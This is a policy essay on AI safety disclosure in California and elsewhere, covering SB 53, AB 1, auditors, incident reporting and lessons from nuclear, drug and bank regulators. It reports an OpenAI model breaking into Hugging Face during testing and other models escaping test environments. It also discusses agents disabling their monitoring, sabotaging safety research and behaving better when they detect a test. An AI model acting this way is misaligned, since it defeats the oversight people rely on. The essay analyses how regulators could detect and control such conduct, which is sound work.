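OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, a month after it announced the hack, it called on legislators to amend the law and "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wants stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

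OpenAI's request may be partly self-interested. The company says its new safeguards have required a lot of engineering and computing power and have delayed its research. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller competitors might struggle to afford such safeguards. Supporting a stricter law also helps OpenAI reassure regulators and investors after the hack. But monitoring would fill a real gap, because a company cannot report an escape it never noticed. Applying the rule only to companies with dangerously capable models could limit the harm to competition.

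Monitoring alone would not give the state much more information, because SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack even after the company found out about it. Legislators would also have to change the definition of a critical safety incident.

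## Who can read and act on what AI developers disclose?

A wider definition of a critical safety incident would bring California more reports, but someone must read them and have the power to respond. Critics of mandated disclosure doubt that consumers can understand and act on what is disclosed. Trained officials should do better if a government has hired enough of them.

The people and agencies that receive information from AI developers have very different powers:

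| Recipient | What it receives | What it can do with bad news |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Pass them to other officials |
| California's attorney general | Information from that office, from employees and from investigations | Sue for penalties |
| New York's new office (from 2027) | Much the same reports as California | Write further rules; the state's attorney general can sue |
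| EU AI Office | Full safety documents and incident reports | Demand more, test models, fine developers, require them to withdraw a model |
| US and UK government institutes | Models that developers agree to have tested | Advise governments and publish findings |
| Independent auditors | Internal records, under a contract | Report failures |
| Investors | Published safety documents and, for listed companies, accounts | Sell shares, vote, sue over false statements |
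| Insurers | Whatever they ask for before agreeing to cover a company | Charge more or refuse cover |
| Journalists and academic researchers | Published safety documents and released models | Publicise problems |

### Two positions for a whole industry

California's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with disasters such as fires and earthquakes, takes AI reports through a confidential portal. The public can also use the portal to report incidents, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

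In early 2026 the governor proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for California's Office of Emergency Services to set up the reporting channels required by SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The office would have 1,914 positions in total under the same budget. The proposal did not mention anyone to evaluate the reports. It also included eight positions and $2.2 million for California's Department of Justice to implement SB 53. In March, the committee's staff recommended leaving both requests open.

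The office has since gained some expertise. Michael Chen joined it as an adviser in June, according to CCST (2026), a council that places scientists in California's government. Chen previously worked at METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, and now advises on safety incidents and on risks from developers' own use of AI, such as sabotage by agents.

The next table compares these numbers with those for older regulators. It uses an illustrative count of eight developers large enough that they must submit the full set of reports to California. The European figure is the Commission's own from 2025, and the nuclear figures are approximate and for the same year.

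| Supervisor | Staff | What they oversee | Staff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's emergency office | 2 proposed positions and 1 adviser | 8 developers | 0.4 |
| The same office plus the state's Department of Justice | 11 | 8 developers | 1.4 |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 | 8 developers, among other work | About 16 if all of them did this |
| Federal Reserve teams at the largest banks (2014) | 15 to 20 | 1 bank group | 15 to 20 |
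| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 | 94 reactors | About 30 |

The comparison is rough because some nuclear staff oversee fuel factories or radioactive materials in hospitals, and many people at the EU AI Office fund research or promote the use of AI. But these differences are too small to explain the gap. The NRC usually stations at least two inspectors at a single plant, as many people as California proposed for receiving reports from every developer.

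How much this matters depends on how many reports arrive. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count triage, or sorting incident reports by urgency, among the early choices that will shape California's oversight for years. The NRC's analysts do this well and set aside most event reports after an initial screening. California's narrow definition probably produces few reports, so a tiny staff may cope for now. A very broad definition might produce 3,650 reports a year. If an expert needed two hours to sort each one, sorting alone would take 7,300 hours a year, or about four full-time staff. Legislators who widen the definition without paying for more staff could therefore make the office worse at spotting serious cases.

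Singer, Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, for which it would need more people who can test models and check developers' claims. The later careers of the report's contributors show that both government and developers want such people. Chen helped write it before he joined the emergency office. Another author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, now works at OpenAI. A state that pays government salaries may struggle to keep experts whom developers also want to hire.

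### Powers without staff, and staff without powers

New York's office will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks and insurers in confidence. That experience should help the office handle secret documents, but it will still need people who can tell a good model evaluation from a bad one.

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers of any recipient, because in a serious case it can require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. It could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how firmly it will act.

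Two government institutes have technical staff who test advanced AI models, sometimes before release, but neither can compel developers to cooperate. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller; Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. An institute that publishes harsh findings risks losing access to the developer's next model. Bank examiners do not face this risk because banks cannot refuse them access.

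### Auditors for hire

Governments that cannot hire enough experts can encourage or force developers to pay for outside ones. On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which creates a system for recognising independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Newsom's office called the laws the first of their kind, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

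Under *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how an organisation can earn official recognition as a verifier. It must consider whether the organisation has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. A developer may pay a verifier at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but it does not remove the pressure that Arthur Andersen faced at Enron, because a developer can still switch verifiers the next year. The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers that do poor work or have conflicts of interest.

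Developers do not have to hire a verifier, but doing so may give them some protection in court. If a model hurts someone and the victim sues, the verifier's audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Careful developers might find this protection worth paying for, but careless ones will probably go without an audit.

AB 1405 binds auditors but not developers. California must open its auditor registry by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may audit AI systems for compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

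An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to write minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators removed the commission and the standards on 24 August, and BSA, the software industry's trade association, welcomed the change. Verifiers will now propose their own tests and measures, so two of them could examine the same model in different ways and reach conclusions that could not be compared.

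BSA still opposed the final bill as premature, because national and international standards for AI audits are still developing. OpenAI supported both laws. BSA has a point, but Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from January 2028 even if there is no agreement on how to do them. California's criteria could at least help a developer choose a competent auditor. They may be ready in time, because Newsom ordered agencies in September to speed up the work. The new date for the criteria is 1 May 2027 (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

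In November a state report recommended going much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing both during training and after release, and expand incident reporting. In an emergency it could order a developer to shut down a model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work with legislators on the proposals from January. Moses notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, though there are faster routes, including a two-thirds vote. A law passed by an ordinary majority in 2027 would therefore normally start in 2028. It might face a federal challenge, since a Justice Department task force is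 targeting the state's AI laws.

### Investors, insurers and outside critics

Investors have far more analysts than any AI regulator, and they can now study Anthropic as a listed company. Its stock market listing in November valued it at $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim and colleagues. Shareholders who dislike what they read can sell, and they can sue if the company misled them. But they have little financial reason to act on a danger that falls mostly on other people. A fund manager may read a safety report mainly to judge whether a new model will be released on time.

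Insurers can ask for private documents before they agree to cover a company, and can charge more if its safeguards look weak. The insurer owned by US reactor operators similarly charges lower premiums to plants with good grades. Insurers can also refuse to cover risks they do not understand. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced clauses they can use to exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer that does provide cover can lose no more than the policy limit, so, like a shareholder, it has only a weak incentive to prevent a catastrophe whose damage would far exceed that limit.

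Journalists and academics can only publicise what they find, and they cannot see the most sensitive reports. California exempts reports by both developers and employees from its public records law, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. Outsiders can still test released models and compare published frameworks, as SaferAI did when it graded twelve companies.

Some of these outsiders may also depend on the companies they watch. Dan Hendrycks, who signed an open letter accusing Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges, claimed that numerous AI safety groups privately agreed with the letter but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed. Hashim and colleagues quote his claim, which does not name any of the groups. If the claim is accurate, developers have more influence over their critics than the number of critics suggests.

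### Three ways a disclosure can fall short

Even a well-staffed recipient needs the right facts. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies laws that make developers describe their training data. It finds three gaps, which can also affect safety disclosures.

The specification gap is the gap between a law's goal and the information it requires. California's AB 2013 makes developers publish a general summary of their training data. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book would learn almost nothing from that summary. She would need at least a tool for checking whether a particular text was in the data. SB 53 has a similar gap. It is meant to reveal catastrophic risks, but California concluded that the law's definition of an incident did not cover the Hugging Face hack.

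Some of what a company must disclose goes unchecked, which leaves an enforcement gap. Outsiders cannot learn from questioning a model whether people consented to the use of their data, and a model can memorise a text without ever repeating it. If a developer publishes a list of its data, researchers may be able to confirm that it used the listed items, but proving that the list is complete is much harder. Officials have the same problem with incidents, since they can investigate an escape that a developer reports but may never learn of one it leaves out.

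The impact gap remains when a company's disclosure is accurate but changes nothing. For example, a developer might accurately report to California's Office of Emergency Services that it uses a dangerous model internally with few safeguards. The office could pass the report on, but it could not make the developer add safeguards.

Shen and colleagues suggest either requiring more revealing disclosures or developing technical methods to verify claims while revealing less. For safety information, an inspector or auditor with access to internal records could also narrow the enforcement gap without publishing those records, but closing the impact gap requires someone with power over the company.

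### Employees who report what the company leaves out

Sometimes officials learn what a developer has left out of its disclosures only because an insider tells them. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who happened to notice that an agent had disabled its monitoring might not qualify. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections late in the bill's passage, according to the California Legislature's analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises such late changes.

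Leaving out contractors is hard to justify, because outside specialists often see a company's problems first. Kei Sugaoka, who warned Japan's government about TEPCO's false records, had inspected the reactors for General Electric, not for TEPCO. SB 53 would not protect a contractor who gave a similar warning after testing an AI developer's models.

Other laws fill part of the gap. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job who report suspected violations of law to the government. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework, so the general law would probably protect an engineer who reported that the developer had skipped a test it promised in its framework. The general law helps much less when the reported danger involves no violation of law. The officials who receive a report must also be able to judge it. A warning that a developer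 had rigged an evaluation would be of little use to an office where nobody understood evaluations.

### Is it worth publishing before regulators are ready?

Some supporters of SB 53 think the state should collect information even before it has enough experts. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that making rules too early may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They defend the law as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended that the state "trust but verify".

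The FDA has never fined anyone for failing to report drug trial results, but outsiders have used the public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, to name the sponsors responsible. They can use AI developers' published safety frameworks in the same way. If a developer drops a promise from one year to the next, anyone can compare the two versions and ask why.

Published promises can also have legal consequences. In his lawsuit over the July hack, California's attorney general calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and cites the company's own reports, which he could find without the emergency office having a large staff.

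Companies can respond by promising less, and SB 53 gives them only a modest incentive to be precise. Legislators cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that developers make reasonably and in good faith.

The case for publishing early also applies only to documents the public can read. A confidential incident report adds nothing to the public record, so researchers cannot compare it with last year's. If the two or three people who receive it in Sacramento do not understand it, nobody outside government can interpret it for them.

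## Which features of the older regimes suit frontier AI, and which do not?

California may soon go well beyond SB 53. A state report in November 2026 recommended mandatory safety standards and outside oversight, and on 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would put much of this into law. It would rename SB 53 the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, is a co-sponsor, according to *RTFB*, a commentary on this bill and a stricter one (Mowshowitz, 2026). Many of these proposals resemble parts of the older regimes, but AI differs from reactors, drugs and banks in ways that affect how well each part would work.

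### How AI differs

Nuclear engineers can estimate how likely a fault is to damage a reactor's core, and the NRC compares that estimate with fixed thresholds. AI researchers have no agreed equivalent. A developer can measure how often a model completes a hacking exercise, but nobody knows how to convert that score into an annual probability of disaster. Rules that depend on a risk estimate, such as the NRC's test of whether a change "more than minimally" increases risk, therefore offer weaker lessons for AI. The problem matters much less for rules about events that staff can observe, such as a model leaving its test environment.

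A reactor keeps the same basic design for decades, so its safety analysis report stays useful. AI developers may replace their best model within months. President Trump set an 18-month limit on reviews of new reactors, but if an agency took that long to review an AI model, it might finish after most people had stopped using it. Rapid change is therefore a reason to avoid long applications and to have short deadlines and supervisors who follow a company continuously.

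AI models can also do harm before anyone releases them, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an internal model might also sabotage safety research or corrupt the next model's training data. Approval at release would come too late to prevent such harm. This danger strengthens the lesson from nuclear power that a regulator should hear about a failed barrier even if nothing has escaped.

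Because there are few frontier developers, an agency could afford to supervise them closely, with a handful of teams instead of thousands. But the small number also makes supervision harder to evaluate. Economists learned how bank supervision works by comparing many banks, whereas one unusual company could distort a comparison of eight AI developers. Readers may also soon work out which developers an anonymous summary of incidents describes.

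Competition between developers is probably the difference that matters most for voluntary schemes. Nuclear operators accepted private grades from their peers partly because they hardly competed on safety. An AI developer that pauses to fix a problem may lose customers to one that does not, which strengthens the case for duties that bind every developer. Competition also makes some disclosures risky. Charnock and colleagues warn that if one company revealed a large shift of computing power into internal AI research, its competitors might speed up their own.

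### A decision that depends on the report

The NRC and the leading medical journals got information because they controlled something applicants wanted, either an operating licence or publication.

The obvious equivalent for AI is permission to release a model. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes a June 2026 order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore could not see what the government expected developers to show.

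*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would give the government power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models before developers use them internally as well as before release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards.

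The best objection to approval is that it requires officials to know how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. Without that knowledge, they might approve everything, making approval a formality, or refuse useful models out of caution. Even a 30-day review is a long time for a company that releases a model every few months.

Officials could avoid some of these difficulties by checking only that a developer's file was complete, meaning that the developer had run the required tests, reported every result and explained how it would respond to the bad ones. A developer with an incomplete file could not use the model for sensitive internal work until it had filed the missing items. Journal editors made a similarly simple check when they asked for a trial's registration number. A complete file would not prove that the model was safe, but the check would delay any developer that skipped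 a test.

AB 1 would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). That timing is right, but the requirement would work better if an official had to confirm that the assessment was complete.

### Listed events and fixed deadlines

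Nuclear event reports are useful because plant staff can recognise most of the listed events and because the list includes near misses. Under SB 53, most kinds of incident become reportable only after somebody has been harmed. AB 1 would extend SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident to cover the kind of loss of control seen in summer 2026. It would also cut the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 24 hours, and from 24 hours to one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

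Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also include near misses, defining an incident as an event that did or could have caused harm. Their framework for designing such a system includes its policy goal, which affects what a report should contain. A report meant to warn other developers must explain the technical cause, whereas a prosecutor would want to know who was responsible.

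A workable list for AI might include four events:

- a model leaves a test environment meant to isolate it;
- a model enters another organisation's computers without permission;
- an agent disables its own monitoring;
- somebody steals a model's weights.

Engineers could recognise each of these without estimating the probability of a disaster.

Recent experience suggests that a short list of reportable events would not yet produce the flood of trivial reports that opponents of a wide definition fear. The Governor of California refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Even if companies reported all of them within a year, the total could well be smaller than the number of reports the NRC already handles annually. The number could rise quickly as companies run more agents, so the agency should be able to revise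 the list.

Staff will often not know within 24 hours why a model misbehaved. The NRC handles a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring a telephone call first and a written explanation later. AB 1 would let California's Office of Emergency Services order a developer to disclose information about an incident, but officials would have to know what to ask for. A standing duty to explain the cause would be more reliable, and the agency could pass the lessons on to other developers.

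### Recording safety tests before running them

Drug trial registration makes it easier to catch researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data. AI developers may face the same temptation. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards if a model scores above a set level on a test of biological knowledge, and a model that needs those safeguards has a 10 percent chance of scoring too low to trigger them on any one run. If the developer runs the test five times, independently, and reports whichever result it likes, the chance that at least one score will be too low is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵).

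To prevent this, a developer could file a dated plan with the regulator before testing begins. The plan would specify the model version, the tests, how hard testers will try to draw out dangerous abilities, and the scores that would trigger more safeguards. For every planned test, the developer would later report the result or explain why it abandoned the test. Like trial registration, this would cost little. The regulator should keep the details private at first, because published questions could end up in a model's training data.

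Just as journals refused to publish unregistered trials, an AI regulator could treat a file as incomplete if the developer had not registered its plan. Someone would also have to compare the plan with the results, which many journals failed to do.

AI safety testing is much less settled than drug trials, however. Testers may discover a new danger halfway through and need to investigate it. Charnock and colleagues note that some benchmarks may soon be so easy that they no longer distinguish between the most capable models. Developers should therefore be free to add tests, as long as they label them as unplanned.

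A registered plan is no help if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how their models score on evaluations of this ability. A high score would be a reason to trust the other results less.

### Prior approval for significant changes

A reactor operator can work out which changes need the NRC's approval by comparing them with a stable safety analysis. An AI developer may keep training a model, give it new tools and use it for different work. If one developer made 200 such changes a week and an official needed a day to review each, the agency would need 40 people for that company alone. Urgent security fixes would wait in the same queue.

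Charnock and colleagues propose reports instead of approvals. A developer would report whenever its use of internal models changed significantly, or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. They discuss a suggestion by Delaney and colleagues that a new report should be due when a change invalidates the developer's safety case, its published argument that it is using its models safely. The developer would have to write a full report after a large jump in ability, but after a quarter with little change it could mostly confirm that the old argument still held.

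This resembles the NRC's procedure but has no approval step, and it shares the weakness that the company judges its own changes. The 90-day limit is an improvement, since a reactor operator may take up to two years to send the NRC a summary. Charnock and colleagues would also make developers report any new use of AI for sensitive work, even if the developer thought its old safety case covered that use. They accept that developers might rush their reports if they had to file them often.

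A few steps in AI development may be dangerous enough to justify making a developer wait before taking them. One is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. California's November recommendations call for a power to cap it, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to prepare for it.

SB 27, a bill introduced on the same day as AB 1, would limit the share of computing power that developers may devote to AI research. It would also make them wait before using a new model for that research. Mowshowitz supports the bill because he thinks the situation is urgent, but says the risk of poor or overly aggressive implementation would have been too great a year earlier. Officials could not enforce such limits without detailed information about how developers use their computers, so SB 27 would depend on disclosure too.

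### A public summary and a confidential file

The European Medicines Agency can publish drug trial reports without exposing every trade secret because it holds the full documents and decides which redactions to accept. AI developers have similar secrets, and some of their information could also help an attacker.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), an early proposal by the legal scholar Noam Kolt and colleagues, considered what safety information developers should report and to whom. Charnock and colleagues apply the question to models that developers use internally. They suggest a general public report, with details going to regulators or trusted evaluators. If a developer cannot answer everything on their list, they would start with four questions. The answers in this table are invented:

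| Question | Public summary | Confidential file |
|---|---|---|
| What worrying behaviour does the developer look for, and how will it respond? | Agents that try to avoid monitoring; staff stop the task | Detection rules and recent alerts |
| How do internal models' abilities differ from those of public models? | Much better at finding software flaws | Full test results |
| What safeguards are in place? | Software checks agents' actions, and staff investigate alerts | Known ways around the software |
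| What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | About 60 percent, by reading the code | Which parts nobody reviews |

A resident or journalist could learn from such a summary that 40 percent of the changes go unreviewed, but not where to attack the system. Separate quarterly reports would also cover work unrelated to a particular release, which a report on a new model might leave out.

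For now, Charnock and colleagues would let developers decide what to publish. Europe's experience with drug companies' redactions is a reason to give a regulator the final decision instead.

Publication could also backfire if developers used a competitor's weaker safeguards to argue that their own were good enough.

### Outside verification with real access

Charnock and colleagues admit that a report on internal models is hard to verify because outsiders cannot normally test those models or examine the systems around them. Verifiers also need enough independence to report bad news, and Enron's auditor lacked it.

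The non-profit METR has shown that access is practical. One of its staff, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. But the companies granted this access voluntarily and could refuse it next time.

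AB 1 would require large developers to accept state-assigned evaluators who work inside their companies. Evaluators would then have less reason to fear losing their next contract over a critical report. The change would also give California more of the verification that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended in 2025.

Federal policy relies more on companies' cooperation. Under a nonbinding accord with the White House, frontier developers are to hire external safety auditors by the end of December 2026 (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Some auditors may therefore start work before they have an agreed standard to apply.

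The shortage of standards is a serious objection to mandatory verification. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) describes how hard it is to audit a general-purpose technology, and the conflicts of interest evaluators have. An accountant can check whether a company received a payment, but an evaluator who fails to make a model do something dangerous may not have tried the right method. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators.

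Verifiers can start with easier questions, such as whether a developer ran its promised tests, kept its monitoring switched on and reported the incidents that appear in its own records. FirstEnergy's false account of its inspections at Davis-Besse concerned facts like these, which someone with enough access could have checked.

### Personal liability for false statements

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive of a listed company can go to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts. This threat is credible only if prosecutors can show that the accounts were false and that the executive knew it.

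A senior officer at an AI developer could certify that the company had run the tests it listed and had reported all the results and every incident it knew about. The company's records would settle most disputes about such claims. But an officer shouldn't have to certify that a model is safe, because experts can honestly disagree about that and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the officer knew the claim was false.

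Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because published safety documents create a record that regulators can use if the claims later prove false. This seems too optimistic, since FirstEnergy and TEPCO both misled their nuclear regulators despite leaving records that investigators could eventually examine.

Executives who fear prosecution may avoid hearing bad news or let lawyers remove anything specific from a report. Personal liability should therefore come with a duty to investigate, much as Sarbanes-Oxley requires managers to assess the controls behind their accounts. Liability also works better if employees can safely contradict what their boss has signed. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53's whistleblower protections, which currently cover too few people.

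### Standing supervision

The legal scholar Peter Wills has proposed supervising frontier AI developers continuously, as examiners supervise large banks. This approach suits frontier AI better than it suits most industries, because the field has few companies and its technology changes quickly.

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan have argued that regulators should focus on frontier AI developers rather than individual models. A supervisor could then examine security, staff incentives and internal uses of AI together, without having to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

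AB 1 moves partly in this direction. Its strongest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whereas SB 53's apply above $500 million in annual revenue. A developer that spent $3 billion on research but sold almost nothing would therefore escape most of SB 53's duties but be covered by AB 1. This is sensible because a company can create danger by using a powerful model internally before earning any revenue from it. AB 1 would still use the size of a model to decide which developers it covers, with a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations instead of SB 53's 10²⁶, according to Mowshowitz.

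The failure of Silicon Valley Bank is the best argument against relying on supervisors, because its examiners saw many of the bank's problems but acted too slowly. Evaluators who work inside an AI company could become just as hesitant, and they would benefit from the same remedies as bank examiners, such as rotation and outside review.

Supervisors also need a way to act on what they find. AB 1 would let California's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident, instead of only passing reports on. This power would be useful in a crisis, but it would not replace the smaller demands that a good examiner makes well before any crisis.

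### The case against stronger rules

Cost is the simplest objection, and the evidence on it is poor. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the staff time or money their proposed reports would require. They expect most of the cost to come at the start, because developers already prepare much of the information for other documents. That is plausible for public summaries, but outside evaluators and repeated tests would cost much more.

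Compliance costs may also favour the largest companies. If every developer had to spend $5 million a year, that would be 5 percent of a $100 million research budget but 0.05 percent of a $10 billion one. Mowshowitz replies that the two California bills place meaningful restrictions only on frontier developers, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. Both points can be true, because the largest companies might be at a disadvantage to exempt ones but have an advantage over a company that had just crossed the threshold.

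This objection applies more strongly to California's November recommendations, which would impose baseline standards and independent oversight on all AI developers (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). A small company whose model cannot do anything especially dangerous should not need the same evaluators as OpenAI.

Critics also worry that paperwork will replace safety work. Few people understand a frontier model well enough to test it, and a developer may ask the same people to write its reports. Legislators can reduce the paperwork by letting developers send the same report to several governments and by dropping questions whose answers nobody uses. They should be more reluctant to drop incident reports, because officials cannot work out what happened in an incident from a general description of a company's procedures.

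False reassurance, such as that given by SVB's satisfactory liquidity grade, is harder to prevent. If an evaluator finds no problem with an AI model, politicians and customers may conclude that no problem exists. Charnock and colleagues also recognise that developers might treat a list of recommended disclosures as the most they need to do. Evaluators should therefore publish what they did not test, and regulators should not describe a model as safe just because its developer has complied with the rules.

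Finally, legislators may set fixed standards before anyone knows which tests work, but waiting is also risky. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem. A law can address both risks by making the duty to test permanent while letting the agency update the tests. The duty to report break-ins can start sooner because it does not depend on better tests.

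### How well each feature transfers

| Feature | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A decision that depends on the report | Transferable with changes | It gives developers a reason to file, but it must come before risky internal use. Until risk standards improve, officials should mainly check that files are complete. |
| Listed events with fixed deadlines | Transferable | Staff can recognise a break-in or an escape without estimating the risk of disaster. The agency must be able to revise the list. |
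| Recording planned safety tests | Transferable with changes | It makes selective reporting easier to catch. Plans may need to stay private, and testers must be free to add new tests. |
| Prior approval for every significant change | Unsuited | Developers change their models too often and have no stable baseline. Prompt reports are better, with approval reserved for a few dangerous steps. |
| A public summary and a confidential file | Transferable | Outsiders can compare companies' claims while officials see the details. The regulator, not the developer, should have the last word on redactions. |
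| Outside verification with real access | Transferable with changes | METR has shown that access is practical. The state should choose the evaluators, who can check facts now but still lack agreed methods for judging a model's safety. |
| Personal liability for false statements | Transferable | Officers can certify tests and known incidents, provided that somebody can check the records. They should not have to guarantee safety. |
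| Standing supervision | Transferable with changes | There are few companies to supervise and they change quickly. Supervisors need power to act early, and outsiders must be able to review their work. |
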